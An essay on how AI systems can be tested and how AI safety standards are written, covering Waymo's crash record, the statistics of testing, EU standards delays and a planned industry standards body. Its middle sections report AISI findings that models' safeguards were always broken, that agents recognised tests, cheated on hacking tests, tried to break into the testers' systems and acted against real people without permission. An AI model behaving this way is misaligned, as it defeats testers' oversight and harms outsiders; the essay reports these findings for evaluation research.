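Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so they give much firmer evidence. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports an outside check by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group funded by insurers. The institute examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and found 81 per cent fewer injury crashes than among human drivers in the same places. That is close to Waymo's figure, although the study also had to use Waymo's count of its own miles.

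The results varied by city. Waymo's rate for all crashes serious enough to report to the police was 76 per cent lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35 per cent lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4 per cent higher, though the cars had driven too little there for this to mean much. A regulator in a new city therefore couldn't assume that the average would apply there.

### New software on new roads

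Different versions of Waymo's system drove its 270 million miles, because the company keeps changing its software and vehicles. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that these changes make it hard to draw firm conclusions from the record. Suppose the current version had driven 20 million miles without a death. Those miles alone would show only that its death rate was below 15 per 100 million miles, which is about 14 times the human rate. To count the miles driven by older versions, Waymo has to argue that the new version is at least as safe as they were.

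The argument is reasonable for a small, well-tested change but weaker when the cars start driving somewhere new. Waymo began carrying passengers on California freeways in November 2025, and its published comparison for miles driven through the end of that year used human crash rates on surface streets.

In May 2026 California restricted Waymo's freeway driving because its cars had entered construction zones. Waymo paused freeway rides nationwide, made corrections and began gradually resuming them in late July. On 5 November three of its cars drove into an active construction closure near Burlingame. In a separate incident, another tried to get around police cars that were holding back traffic.

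California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, quotes the department's complaint about "recurring incursions by its vehicles into active construction zones". Waymo again stopped driverless freeway rides across the country.

The corrections after May had not solved the problem, as Littlewood and Strigini would have warned. But Waymo said the November incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so they would not appear in its crash statistics. The cars could be much safer than human drivers overall and still have a dangerous weakness in one setting. The regulator was right to act without waiting for enough crashes to calculate a rate.

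### Why a general-purpose model is harder to test

People agree that a car has failed if it hits a pedestrian. Butler and Finelli could call a program correct or incorrect because it had a specification. Nobody has written a complete specification for a general-purpose chatbot. If a user describes chest pain, the chatbot might recommend an ambulance, ask more questions or refuse to give medical advice, and doctors could disagree about which of these is a failure. Two testers could therefore watch the same chatbot and report different failure rates.

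General-purpose models also have no fixed mix of inputs. The rule of three works only if the test requests resemble the real ones. Suppose a chatbot passes 3,000 tests in English, which suggests a failure rate below 1 in 1,000. After release, 1 per cent of users write in a language the tests left out, and the chatbot fails one in five of them. These users alone produce a failure rate of:

1/100 × 1/5 = 1/500

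That is twice the supposed maximum, even if the chatbot never fails anyone else. Littlewood and Strigini made the same point about ordinary software. They said that a program's reliability depends on its environment, and that nobody knew how to convert a result from one environment to another.

The third difficulty is that some users look for failures on purpose. Suppose one in a million rewordings of a dangerous request gets past a model's safeguards. A tester who tried 100,000 random rewordings would have a 90 per cent chance of finding nothing. An attacker whose software tried five million would almost certainly succeed, and could then reuse the wording that worked.

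The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has broken through the safeguards of every system it has tested in this way. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes progress between generations of models, with the time AISI's testers took to find a general method of breaking through safeguards rising from minutes to several hours. In February 2026, however, AISI announced an automated technique that generates such methods against the best-defended systems. A standard for deliberate misuse could therefore be based on how much skill, time and money an attack takes, which is easier to interpret than a failure rate for random requests.

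### Right once and right every time

Most published tests of AI models report how often a model answers correctly on a single try. *Humanity's First Exam*, by Google researchers (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), tests whether models keep getting simple things right. It has 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 sets of four, and the four questions in a set test the same skill with small changes of detail.

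Researchers put every question to 18 models six times. They used the results to estimate how often each model would answer all four questions in a set correctly four times each, for 16 correct answers in a row.

| Model | Correct on a single try | Correct on all 16 tries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
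| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 25.6% |

Claude Opus 5.5 was less than 7 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries, but 29 points behind when it had to be right every time. An office that uses a model to read thousands of forms would care much more about the second figure.

These rates don't apply directly to everyday use. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that had caused at least one model to fail, so the test exaggerates how often models get easy questions wrong. People answered only about 91 per cent of the original questions in the final sets correctly, and nobody tested whether they would answer correctly 16 times in a row.

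The pattern of errors is more useful for anyone writing a standard. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors had been scattered at random, it would have answered correctly on all 16 tries only about 70 per cent of the time. It did much better because it tended to fail the same few questions every time. Repeating a question therefore adds little evidence about the others. A tester who asked such a model 300 questions ten times each would have 3,000 results, but the rule of three would justify an upper limit on the failure rate closer to 1 in 100 than 1 in 1,000.

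A model could also pass one question and fail a very similar one. In one set of four versions of a question about the positions of objects, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version. That version accounted for 78 wrong answers, and the other three for 11 in total. A test that included only one of those three would have missed the problem in most of these models.

The score also depended on choices that a standard would have to fix in advance. Gemini 3.6 Flash got all 16 tries right 45 per cent of the time when it could reason at length before answering, but only 8 per cent of the time with reasoning switched off. A company could pass the test with reasoning switched on, then sell the system with it switched off. Kelly and colleagues also counted refusals as failures. Counting them as correct would have raised Claude Opus 5.5's score from 63 per cent to 67.

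### Models that recognise a test

Unlike an aircraft engine, an AI agent can sometimes tell that it is being tested, and it might then behave better than usual. In April 2026 AISI described an experiment in which it put an open-source agent in a sandbox, a closed-off computer environment for testing. Despite precautions, the agent identified AISI by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research.

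The experiment showed that an agent could recognise a test, but not that it behaved differently as a result. If models do behave differently when they recognise a test, testers could lose much of their evidence. Suppose a model passes 1,000 safety tests but recognises 900 of them. Only the other 100, which the tester may not be able to identify, provide much evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use, so the upper limit that testing can place on its failure rate rises from 0.3 per cent to 3 per cent.

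Models can also undermine a test by cheating. In July AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its tests of hacking ability. AISI treats its figures as minimums because its program for detecting cheating may miss some cases. In one test, which was impossible to solve because of a setup mistake, the model wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's testing systems, and set off a security alert.

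Testers can make tests harder for a model to recognise by making them more realistic, but the more a test resembles the real world, the more damage a model can do during it. Later in the summer, AISI disclosed that agents in a routine hacking test had taken sustained action against real people and organisations without permission. AISI has since tightened the security of its tests and says that more work remains.

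Testers can also read the reasoning that many models write out before they act. If a model writes that it is probably in a test, the tester can discount the result. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, published by AISI in May 2026) examines how oversight could get worse and reports interviews with 25 experts about how well such checks might hold up as AI advances. Testers would learn little from written reasoning if a model could solve hard problems without it, or could control what that reasoning revealed. A standard that relied on written reasoning would therefore need a way to check that each new model's reasoning was still informative.

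### Putting different kinds of evidence together

Safety engineers answer that nobody should rely on tests alone. A safety case can combine them with evidence about the design, the developer's methods and earlier products. Suppose such evidence gives engineers good reason to be 90 per cent sure that a system fails only once in a million uses, but leaves a 10 per cent chance that a hidden flaw makes it fail once in 1,000. If they then run 3,000 trials without a failure, the chance that the system is flawed drops from 10 per cent to about 0.6 per cent, because a flawed system would pass all those trials only 5 per cent of the time.

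The tests were valuable here, but the figure of one in a million came from reasons the engineers had before testing. A system that failed once in 100,000 uses would also have had a 97 per cent chance of passing, so the trials could hardly distinguish between the two failure rates. Littlewood and Strigini expected combined evidence to support somewhat stronger claims, but nothing close to one in a billion.

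They were particularly doubtful about arguments from a good track record. If a development method has produced ten safe products out of ten, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that the next product will be safe is:

(10 + 1) / (10 + 2) ≈ 92%

That leaves a 1 in 12 chance of an unsafe product, and the calculation assumes that the new product resembles the old ones. Developers of frontier models have fewer precedents, and they build each model to do things its predecessors couldn't.

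A better solution is to design the surroundings so that the software doesn't need extreme reliability. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidance under which nobody could assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands. The rest of the plant's safety had to come from something other than the software. Showing a failure rate of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 failure-free trials, which is practical for many AI systems.

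The extra protection still has to be independent of the software, and testing is a poor way to prove that it is. In an example from Butler and Finelli, two programs each fail once in 100,000 hours. If they were independent, they would fail together about once in ten billion hours. If they instead failed together once in ten million hours, a tester could run them for 100 years and probably never see it happen. Physical separation, as with the warehouse cart's laser scanner, is more convincing evidence of independence than a long run of successful tests.

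### Releasing in stages and counting failures

A developer can also gather evidence by releasing a system gradually. After n uses without a failure, the rule of three suggests that the next n uses will bring fewer than three failures on average. A company can therefore limit the harm it risks at each stage by only doubling its users. If it multiplies them by 100, it could face almost 300 failures. According to Paoletto, Waymo also works in stages, testing first on closed courses and then in phases on public roads.

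Releasing a system in stages suits systems whose mistakes people can correct. It is a poor way to discover whether a model will help someone build a biological weapon, because even one failure may be unacceptable. Early users may also differ from later ones. A few hundred trusted customers, for example, are unlikely to attack a model as persistently as the public will.

Staged release works only if someone counts the failures, which is hard even when the failures are car crashes. Researchers at IIHS started with reports that several companies had filed with the American road safety regulator. They had to remove hundreds of duplicates, as well as incidents that were not real crashes. Of the 736 remaining crashes in which a car was driving itself on a public road, they judged only 22 per cent serious enough for an ordinary driver to report to the police. People also fail to report about half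 of their crashes.

The researchers could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because companies have to report crashes but not the miles they drive, and only Waymo published its mileage. A register of AI incidents would have the same gap unless developers also reported how often people used each system. A thousand complaints about a chatbot could mean that it fails often or that it has a hundred million users. The register would also need to record the version of each system, so that an earlier version's good record didn't hide failures in a newer one.

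### Shared methods for testing

Government institutes have begun to agree on how to run the tests. Their International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has members in the European Union and nine countries, including the United States, Japan and Kenya. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the network's first guidance, which is for independent testers and which the network completed in July.

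The guidance covers how to choose a test that fits its purpose, make results comparable, draw out a model's full abilities, and run and record the tests. It deals with the settings under which a model answers and the rules for scoring it, which are the choices that changed the results in *Humanity's First Exam*. Common rules would therefore make it harder for a company to pick whichever setup makes its model look best.

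Members of the network have also written about questions they haven't settled. Singapore's institute examined how to test a complete AI system in realistic conditions, since customers use a model together with other software. Canada's institute argued that testers should publish as much as possible but withhold details that would help attackers or let developers train their models on the test. France's institute advised testers with little time to start by asking which results would change the decision at stake.

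Two laboratories that follow the same guidance should get similar results for the same model, but both could still be wrong about how it will behave in use. Although the network has made tests easier to compare, no shared method can justify a pass mark until someone has checked the test against real failures.

### What would settle the question

The most useful study would compare test results before release with failures afterwards. For example, the developers of 40 customer-service chatbots would each give an independent body their test results and a forecast, such as two serious errors per 10,000 conversations. The body would then check a random sample of real conversations, using the same definition of an error, and repeat this for every major update. The study would have to include systems that did badly in the tests, because studying only the best ones couldn't show whether test results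 distinguish good systems from bad ones.

If the forecasts were usually close, regulators could set a pass mark with some confidence. If the tests only ranked the chatbots correctly, buyers could use them to choose between products, but a certificate based on the tests would overstate what they had shown. If neither the forecasts nor the rankings were reliable, developers should still use the tests to find faults but stop presenting the scores as evidence of safety.

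Engineers have made successful forecasts of this kind for ordinary software with modest reliability targets. Littlewood and Strigini cite a project in which testers chose inputs that matched real use, and the program later performed as they had predicted. AI researchers would also need to learn whether the forecasts still hold for a new version or a new group of users.

The same study could measure how much models change their behaviour when they recognise a test. Researchers could copy real tasks from consenting customers, remove personal details and mix them with ordinary test questions. If a model behaved worse on the copied tasks than on equally difficult test questions, the test scores would overstate its safety, and the size of the gap would suggest how much to discount them.

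Researchers cannot check forecasts of catastrophes this way, because they would have to count actual catastrophes. They could instead count events that might lead to one, such as an agent getting around a restriction or a safeguard failing to stop a dangerous request. California's regulator did something similar when it acted on cars entering construction zones without waiting for anyone to be hurt. Researchers would still need an argument, as well as the count, to show that fewer such events mean a lower risk of catastrophe.

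## Can standards be written before the technology has changed?

Checking test results against real failures could take a year or more, and a committee would then have to agree on how to change the standard. Developers would release several new models in the meantime. Whether standards can keep up depends on how quickly committees work and how much of a standard each new model makes obsolete. The European Union is a good test of how quickly committees work, because it set deadlines for its AI standards and missed them.

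### How the EU missed its deadlines

The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on high-risk AI systems in May 2023 and gave them until April 2025. The EU did not publish the AI Act until July 2024, so for more than half of that time the experts were writing standards for a law that could still change.

By April 2025 the two bodies expected to finish in 2026. Kroet's *EU Commission ready to step in if AI standards delayed* reports that the Commission said it might offer companies "temporary alternative solutions". The Commission issued a revised request in June. The drafting committee's slides, in the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), give the new deadline as August 2026, but the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its researchers updated in October 2026, gives it as August 2025. The committee had finished only one of the standards by August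 2026, so it missed the deadline on either date.

The emergency measures of October 2025 gave six late drafts to a small group and let some drafts skip the final vote. The working groups responsible for those six would receive them for information and final comments. CEN and CENELEC said that if a draft skipped the vote, the committee would deal with any comments from the public consultation in the next edition. The committee might therefore publish a standard containing a mistake that someone had already pointed out.

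Under these changes, experts outside the small group would comment on drafts instead of writing them. In *Navigating the AI Act standards maze*, Smith describes heated debates among the experts over working methods, participation rules and governance. He attributes them to a conflict between meeting the August 2026 deadline and producing sound standards with broad support.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed applying the rules for high-risk systems to companies only once standards and other support were ready, so delays in writing standards could have held up the law. The final version set fixed dates instead, 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for the rest. Parliament approved it on 16 June 2026 and the member states' governments on 29 June, according to the Council of the EU (2026). The regulation took effect on 27 July, six days before the first of these duties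 would have begun. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the postponement to late standards and also to national governments that were late in setting up arrangements for supervision and conformity assessment.

Without the postponement, companies would have had three weeks to implement EN 18286, the quality management standard adopted on 12 July. Following it would not have given them a presumption of conformity until the Commission cited it on 14 October.

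### The standards still to come

The European Parliament's researchers reported in late October that the other standards were still in development. The table gives the latest stage reported for each. The committee may not have met the planned dates.

| Subject | Latest reported stage |
|---|---|
| Quality management (EN 18286) | Published in July 2026 and cited in October |
| Risk management (prEN 18228) | German public consultation closed on 11 November 2026 |
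| Logging, transparency and human oversight (prEN 18229-1) | Sent to national bodies for comment, with consultation planned for January 2026 |
| Accuracy and robustness (prEN 18229-2) | Consultation planned for February 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | Experts began rewriting the draft in late 2025 |
| Conformity assessment | Consultation planned for February 2026 |
| Datasets and bias | Working drafts planned for late 2025 or early 2026 |

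The risk-management draft shows how long even the early stages take. Work began in April 2024, and the European consultation ran from 7 May to 6 July 2026, according to ISS's *AI Risk Management* (2026), a listing by Serbia's standards body. DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) records that the German body held its own consultation in the autumn. To save time, the experts had set aside material for a catalogue of AI risks and planned to return to it in 2026. Companies may therefore get a procedure for finding hazards before they get a list of hazards to look for.

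Work on harmonised standards for general-purpose models has not begun because the Commission has not asked for any. The Commission refers developers to the code of practice, which experts drafted in nine months. But the European Parliament's researchers point out that only a harmonised standard can give a developer the presumption of conformity.

### Slow by ordinary standards?

Three years is a normal time for writing a standard. An ordinary ISO standard takes about that long from proposal to publication. CEN-CENELEC's *Unlocking Europe’s Prosperity* gives averages for European harmonised standards in 2024. The Commission took 1.7 years to prepare and adopt a request, the committees took 3.1 years to draft a standard of their own, and publication and citation took another 1.2 years:

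1.7 + 3.1 + 1.2 = 6 years

EN 18286 was finished a little over three years after the Commission's request, which is almost exactly the average time. The Commission then cited it in three months, much faster than average. The committee was late mainly because the Commission had set an unrealistic deadline. The original deadline allowed only 23 months to draft the first standards of their kind, less than two-thirds of the usual time.

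The new deadline could also be tight. The Commission now takes an average of 0.7 years to cite a finished standard. At that speed, CEN and CENELEC would have to publish the remaining standards by about the end of March 2027 for companies to have the presumption of conformity on 2 December. If the Commission worked as fast as it did on EN 18286, CEN and CENELEC could publish as late as early September, but companies would then have no time to adopt the standards before the law applied.

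### Why the committees take so long

To meet the Commission's request, the committee has to write five main standards and several supporting ones, and most must work in every industry. The same risk-management standard has to suit software that marks exams and software that controls a power grid, so no single limit on errors would make sense. According to DIN, the draft requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify the acceptable level. This allows one standard to cover every industry, but leaves each company to make the most difficult decision, which is how much risk to accept.

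The committee is also unusually large. About 200 people from 22 European countries registered for its meeting in November 2025, according to ETUC, and Smith counts hundreds of experts in all. At that time the group working on risk management was dealing with more than 400 requests to reconsider points in its draft. At 15 minutes each, the requests would take 100 hours, or a two-hour meeting every week for almost a year.

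Even so, the Commission attributed the delays largely to a shortage of technical expertise. Standards bodies don't pay the experts who write for them. A large company can lend an engineer to a committee for several years, but a small firm or a charity may be unable to spare anyone. Small organisations may also have to pay a fee to take part. A trade union adviser complained about this at a hearing summarised in *Revision of the EU Standardisation Framework* (2026), from the European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body. Many of the AI experts had never written a standard. In December 2025 the group working on datasets was still asking for more contributions.

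Consensus also takes time. An expert who loses an argument in a working group can raise it again through a national standards body or in the public consultation, and the committee has to consider it each time. This catches mistakes and gives people outside the industry a chance to object, but it also lets anyone who would benefit from delay keep an argument going. The committee has since set strict time limits for resolving comments.

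Another explanation is that the Europeans had no suitable international standard to adopt. ISO/IEC 42001 did not fully match the AI Act, and Smith says the EU asked for standards in areas with no established state of the art. That must have made the work harder, but adopting an international text does not reliably save time. In 2024, harmonised standards based on ISO or IEC work took an average of 4.4 years to draft, against 3.1 years for those the Europeans wrote themselves.

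Finally, the drafts undergo legal review. The European Commission increased its oversight of harmonised standards after a 2016 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice. The Commission told the Ombudsman that seven of its officials follow the AI committee's work and that about a dozen reviewed all the drafts in February 2025. A later review found that the cybersecurity draft could not yet support a presumption of conformity, so the experts began a comprehensive rewrite.

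CEN and CENELEC say that such checks are the main reason harmonised standards take longer. Standards they write in Europe without this legal role take 2.6 years to draft, half a year less than harmonised ones. But both organisations have an interest in blaming the Commission, and standards that support laws may also cover harder subjects. The checks do serve a purpose, because a gap in a standard that gives a presumption of conformity can become a gap in the law.

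Smith points out that the revision of Europe's cement standard has dragged on for more than a decade, so AI's novelty can't be the whole reason its standards are slow to write. Committees may remain slow even after the science of AI settles.

### What fourteen months can do to a standard

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems run by the research group Epoch AI. When its hardest tier came out in July 2025, the best AI model solved about 5 per cent. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a revised version, as QbitAI reported that month in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning that its problems had become too easy to reveal differences between the best models. That change took 14 months, while the European experts took 25 months to get their risk-management draft from the start of work to public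 consultation.

Abilities that matter more directly for safety have also grown quickly. AISI found that the length of the hacking tasks that frontier models can complete on their own was doubling every few months, and that the doubling had sped up. If an ability doubles every six months, then over the three years it takes to write an average standard it grows by a factor of:

2⁶ = 64

FrontierMath is not a safety test, but the same thing could happen to one. It could have happened, for example, if a committee had published a standard in July 2025 for models that might help someone make a chemical weapon, and the models' knowledge of chemistry had then improved as fast as their mathematics.

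| Clause in the standard | Fourteen months later |
|---|---|
| Test every model for dangerous abilities before release | Still useful |
| Use this set of 50 questions | Too easy to show which models are more dangerous |
| Add safeguards if the model scores above 50 per cent | Applies to every leading model, however much they differ |
| Allow the model one hour of computing for each question | May hide what the model can do with more |
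| Calculate the margin of error in this way | Still useful |
| Name the manager who approves the release, and keep the results | Still useful |

The clause on computing time is a realistic example. AISI found that raising a test's computing limit changes how capable an AI agent appears and how difficult a task it can solve. A limit that seemed generous when the committee chose it could later make a dangerous model look safe.

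An outdated clause can make a standard either too strict or too weak. If every new model crosses an old threshold for dangerous abilities, developers may spend money on safeguards that some models don't need. Developers may also learn to train for an old test of safeguards until every model passes, and customers then get a certificate that is no longer good evidence that the safeguards work. The second problem is worse, and it is harder to notice because developers have no reason to complain about a test they pass.

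The clauses that last longest are mostly about what people must do, such as assigning responsibility, keeping records and reporting accidents. EN 18286, which the EU has completed, consists largely of such clauses, so it is likely to go out of date most slowly. The EU has not finished the standards on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, which have to deal more closely with the technology and are most at risk of being out of date by the time they are published.

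### Separating the goal from the test

A committee could put the lasting requirements in one document and the test methods in another. The first might require a chatbot to resist attempts to get dangerous information from it. The second would describe the attacks that testers must try, and a smaller group could revise it every few months without changing the requirements.

The European committee already does this to some extent. Its draft on accuracy and robustness covers AI systems in general, while separate documents describe how to evaluate computer vision and language processing. If someone invents a better test for vision systems, the committee can revise the vision document alone.

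The drawback is that the test largely determines how strict the standard is. Suppose the old test used 1,000 questions from ordinary users, and the new one gives professional attackers a week to break the chatbot's safeguards. A product that passed the old test could fail the new one, even though the standard's goal hasn't changed. Companies and consumer groups would both want a say in the choice of test, so the argument might move from the large committee to the small one.

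European law also slows revision. The Official Journal cites a particular edition of a standard, such as EN 18286:2026, so a revised test method would need its own review and citation before it gave anyone a presumption of conformity. Citation currently takes 0.7 years on average, so a method that experts revised in three months would take almost a year in total to gain legal effect. The EU could let a small group's revisions take effect automatically, but that group would then change the effect of a law without the Commission's review.

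### Starting with a finished draft

Standards committees spend much of their time producing a draft for their members to debate. Since 2025 NIST, the American standards agency, has been trying to shorten this stage with "zero drafts". Its staff collect suggestions from the public, write a preliminary standard, and offer it to a standards body as a starting point. Early topics include how to document AI models and datasets, and how to test AI systems.

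People who can't spend three years on a committee can still send NIST a few pages of comments. The agency can also pay staff to write drafts, which eases the shortage of volunteers. But whoever writes the first draft has a lot of influence over the final version, because it is easier to change a clause than to add a subject the draft left out. Critics could reasonably worry about a government agency having that influence over a process that is supposed to be independent.

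A zero draft also leaves the rest of the process unchanged. If it cut nine months from Europe's 37-month average, drafting would still take 28 months, twice as long as FrontierMath's hardest tier lasted. It would have helped least with problems such as the 400 requests about the risk-management draft, because the experts who made them already had a text.

### Provisional rules

Standards bodies can publish a provisional text and improve it later. ISO did this with its specification for AI in cars, ISO/PAS 8800, and marked it for revision 14 months after publication. Engineers had something to work with in the meantime, and the revision can draw on their experience.

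The Commission wants to make more use of this approach, and in October 2026 it proposed a law that would let companies use interim documents to help show that they comply while a committee finishes the full standard. According to EUbusiness' *EU strengthens standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026), the proposal would also set clearer deadlines, allow more use of specifications from outside the official standards bodies, and let other organisations help with urgent technical work. The Commission estimates that these changes would cut the average time to produce a standard from six years to four. That would still be more than three times as long as FrontierMath's hardest tier lasted. Parliament and the member states still have to approve the law.

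The proposal also requires the standards bodies to involve more small companies, civil society groups and academics. They could supply some of the missing expertise, but the AI committee's slides attribute its delays partly to the need for consensus among different groups and to the large number of newcomers. A faster process with more participants will need more money or more full-time staff.

If no suitable standard is ready, the Commission could adopt its own technical rules, called "common specifications". This could be quick because the rules do not need a committee's consensus. But *Common Specifications*, a policy brief from Sweden's trade agency, Kommerskollegium, warns that extending them before the wider reform could create fragmentation and uncertainty, and that copyright questions remain unresolved.

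A company could also have to pay for compliance twice, for example if it spends €200,000 redesigning its records to follow a provisional rule and the final standard requires a different format. The Commission could let it keep the old format for two years, but that would be a poor solution if the provisional rule was changed because it was unsafe. Provisional rules therefore work best for things that are cheap to change, such as a test procedure, and worst for the design of a product that will be in use for decades.

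### Best practice first

Britain has started with advice instead of formal standards. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published on 12 October 2026, says that AI progress has outpaced several practices for managing risk and overseeing frontier systems. It adds that risks now appear earlier, while companies are still developing their models. A standard that applied only at release would miss those risks.

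AISI plans to work with developers and others to establish best practice, which could later inform formal standards. This approach makes sense when the main problem is a lack of knowledge. AISI has tested frontier models for three years, and it can revise its advice when a test stops working, without waiting for national votes or a citation in an official journal. Developers may also be more willing to discuss a failed safeguard if this leads to advice rather than an immediate legal duty.

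The drawback is that nobody has to follow AISI's advice. AISI says it is not trying to impose requirements on developers, and *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that it has no legal power to make companies share their models. It depends on their goodwill for the evidence behind its advice. A company could stop cooperating just when its models became most dangerous.

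Advice can also be slow to produce. The international network that AISI belongs to formed in 2024 but did not complete its testing guidance until July 2026. Its members spent only part of that time writing the guidance, but even a small group of specialists needs time to agree.

Best practice and formal standards could still work well together. If AISI and the developers revised a practice for each new generation of models, a standards committee could see which parts stayed the same, put those into a standard, and leave the rest as advice. The standard would come late, but it would be less likely to need rewriting as soon as it was published.

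### A trial of faster standards

The critical question is whether experts can agree on a replacement for a test method within one generation of models, say six months. A standards body could find out without waiting for a new law by publishing a method for measuring how much skill an attacker needs to break through a chatbot's safeguards, and stating in advance what would trigger a revision. The trigger could be that nine out of ten leading models pass, or that someone finds a way to pass without making the chatbot safer.

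When that happened, a paid group of five or six specialists would write a replacement, and the full committee would vote on it. Suppose 80 of 100 members had supported the original standard. The faster process would have worked if at least 80 supported the replacement within six months and two laboratories got similar results when they used it on the same chatbot. If support fell to 55, the specialists would have saved time by overriding people who disagreed. The body would need to repeat the trial over several generations of models, because the first revision might be unusually easy.

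It should also record who voted against the change and why. Twenty votes against it from companies whose products failed the new test would be less worrying than twenty from independent security researchers who thought the test measured the wrong thing.

CEN and CENELEC have already begun a rougher version of this trial. When a draft skips the final vote, its unresolved comments are carried over to the next edition, which the committee is supposed to start immediately after publication. Outsiders could count how many of those comments identified real mistakes and how long the committee took to correct them. The emergency measures would have been a reasonable way to publish standards sooner if corrected editions appeared within a year. But if companies were still following the uncorrected text in 2029, they would have used worse standards for years so that the committee could save a few months.

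## Who should write the standards, and what would make developers follow them?

A small paid group might revise a test method within months, but its members would be hard to choose. Most people who know frontier models well work for the companies a standard would bind, or did until recently. They know which tests an unsafe model can pass, so a committee that leaves them out may miss the real dangers. But their employers may gain billions from a lenient rule, and a committee that relies on them may write requirements those companies already meet.

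Experts also move between companies, governments and research groups. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a report on California's frontier AI law, had thirteen writers and five advisers. By the time the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, published it in November, one writer had joined Anthropic and one adviser had joined OpenAI. Another writer had joined the California Office of Emergency Services, which collects the incident reports that the law requires. Such moves are normal in a young field, and barring anyone with ties to a developer from writing standards would exclude much of the available expertise.

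One way around this is to divide the work. Company engineers can draft a test, outsiders can decide what result counts as a pass, and a regulator can punish a developer that ignores the test.

### Committees and government institutes

International committees such as ISO's give every participating country a say, and companies around the world already follow their standards. Their main weakness for AI is that volunteers from universities or consumer groups can't examine an unreleased model, so the developer's experts can make claims about it that nobody else on the committee can check.

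Government institutes can examine unreleased models when developers agree. AISI pays its own testers and has no product to sell, and its American counterpart does similar work. But both institutes depend on developers' goodwill, which gives them a reason to avoid writing a standard that a leading model would fail.

Their priorities can also change with the government. The Biden administration announced a US AI Safety Institute in November 2023. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and presented it as the industry's main contact in government for testing. Britain had changed "Safety" to "Security" in its institute's name in February 2025. Both institutes continued to test models, but a standard has to keep its meaning when the government changes.

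### The planned Standards Authority

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called for an American organisation to test the most powerful AI systems before release. He proposed modelling it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that oversees American brokerage firms. He expected industry to provide most of the money, because large-scale tests need expensive staff and a lot of computing power.

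OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on the idea of an AI standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that the three companies had begun talking before Amodei publicly called for coordination on testing and auditing.

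Google, OpenAI and Anthropic first wanted a body with federal oversight. The White House drafted an executive order, but it did not win enough support inside the administration. The fullest retelling, 李's Chinese-language *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, attributes the failure to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government did more.

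They are now going ahead without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. The group's tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. In late September, the companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

The body would support outside testing of models before release and write rules for reporting safety and security incidents. It would also certify independent auditors and specify what companies must do to keep their existing voluntary commitments. The working group had not decided whether the body should run tests itself. CAISI already runs some, but part of the group doubts CAISI has the resources to do enough.

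Stan (2026) points out in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that nobody has set out the Standards Authority's enforcement powers. This is the most serious gap in the plan. If membership is voluntary, a developer that dislikes a decision can leave. Members could sign contracts that impose a penalty for releasing a model without approval, but they would need legal advice first, because competitors who agree to hold back each other's products may break antitrust law.

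Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to who would write them. His worry is reasonable, since the founders could choose requirements that suit their own methods. The plan may also leave out companies that need oversight. According to 李, the first round of assessments will probably not include Meta or many developers of open models. The standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough, and they would have to follow rules they had little part in writing.

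Other critics doubt that self-regulation can work. Bill Gates has called it insufficient for AI. A person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum, an earlier industry group that the same three companies founded with Microsoft, said that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by creating a new organisation.

Well-chosen leaders could make the body more credible. The working group has considered candidates including Condoleezza Rice, a former US secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, who was President Biden's science adviser. Possible scientific advisers include Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. The group had not yet approached everyone on its list. Even a respected chief executive would have little independence if the members could dismiss that person or cut the budget after an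 unwelcome decision.

### Who sits on the European committee

Companies can also dominate a committee that is open to everyone. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, searched online for members of the European committee that writes standards for the AI Act. Its *Bias baked in* (2025) reports finding 143, mostly through their own posts.

| Background | People | Share |
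|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Other | 29 | 20% |

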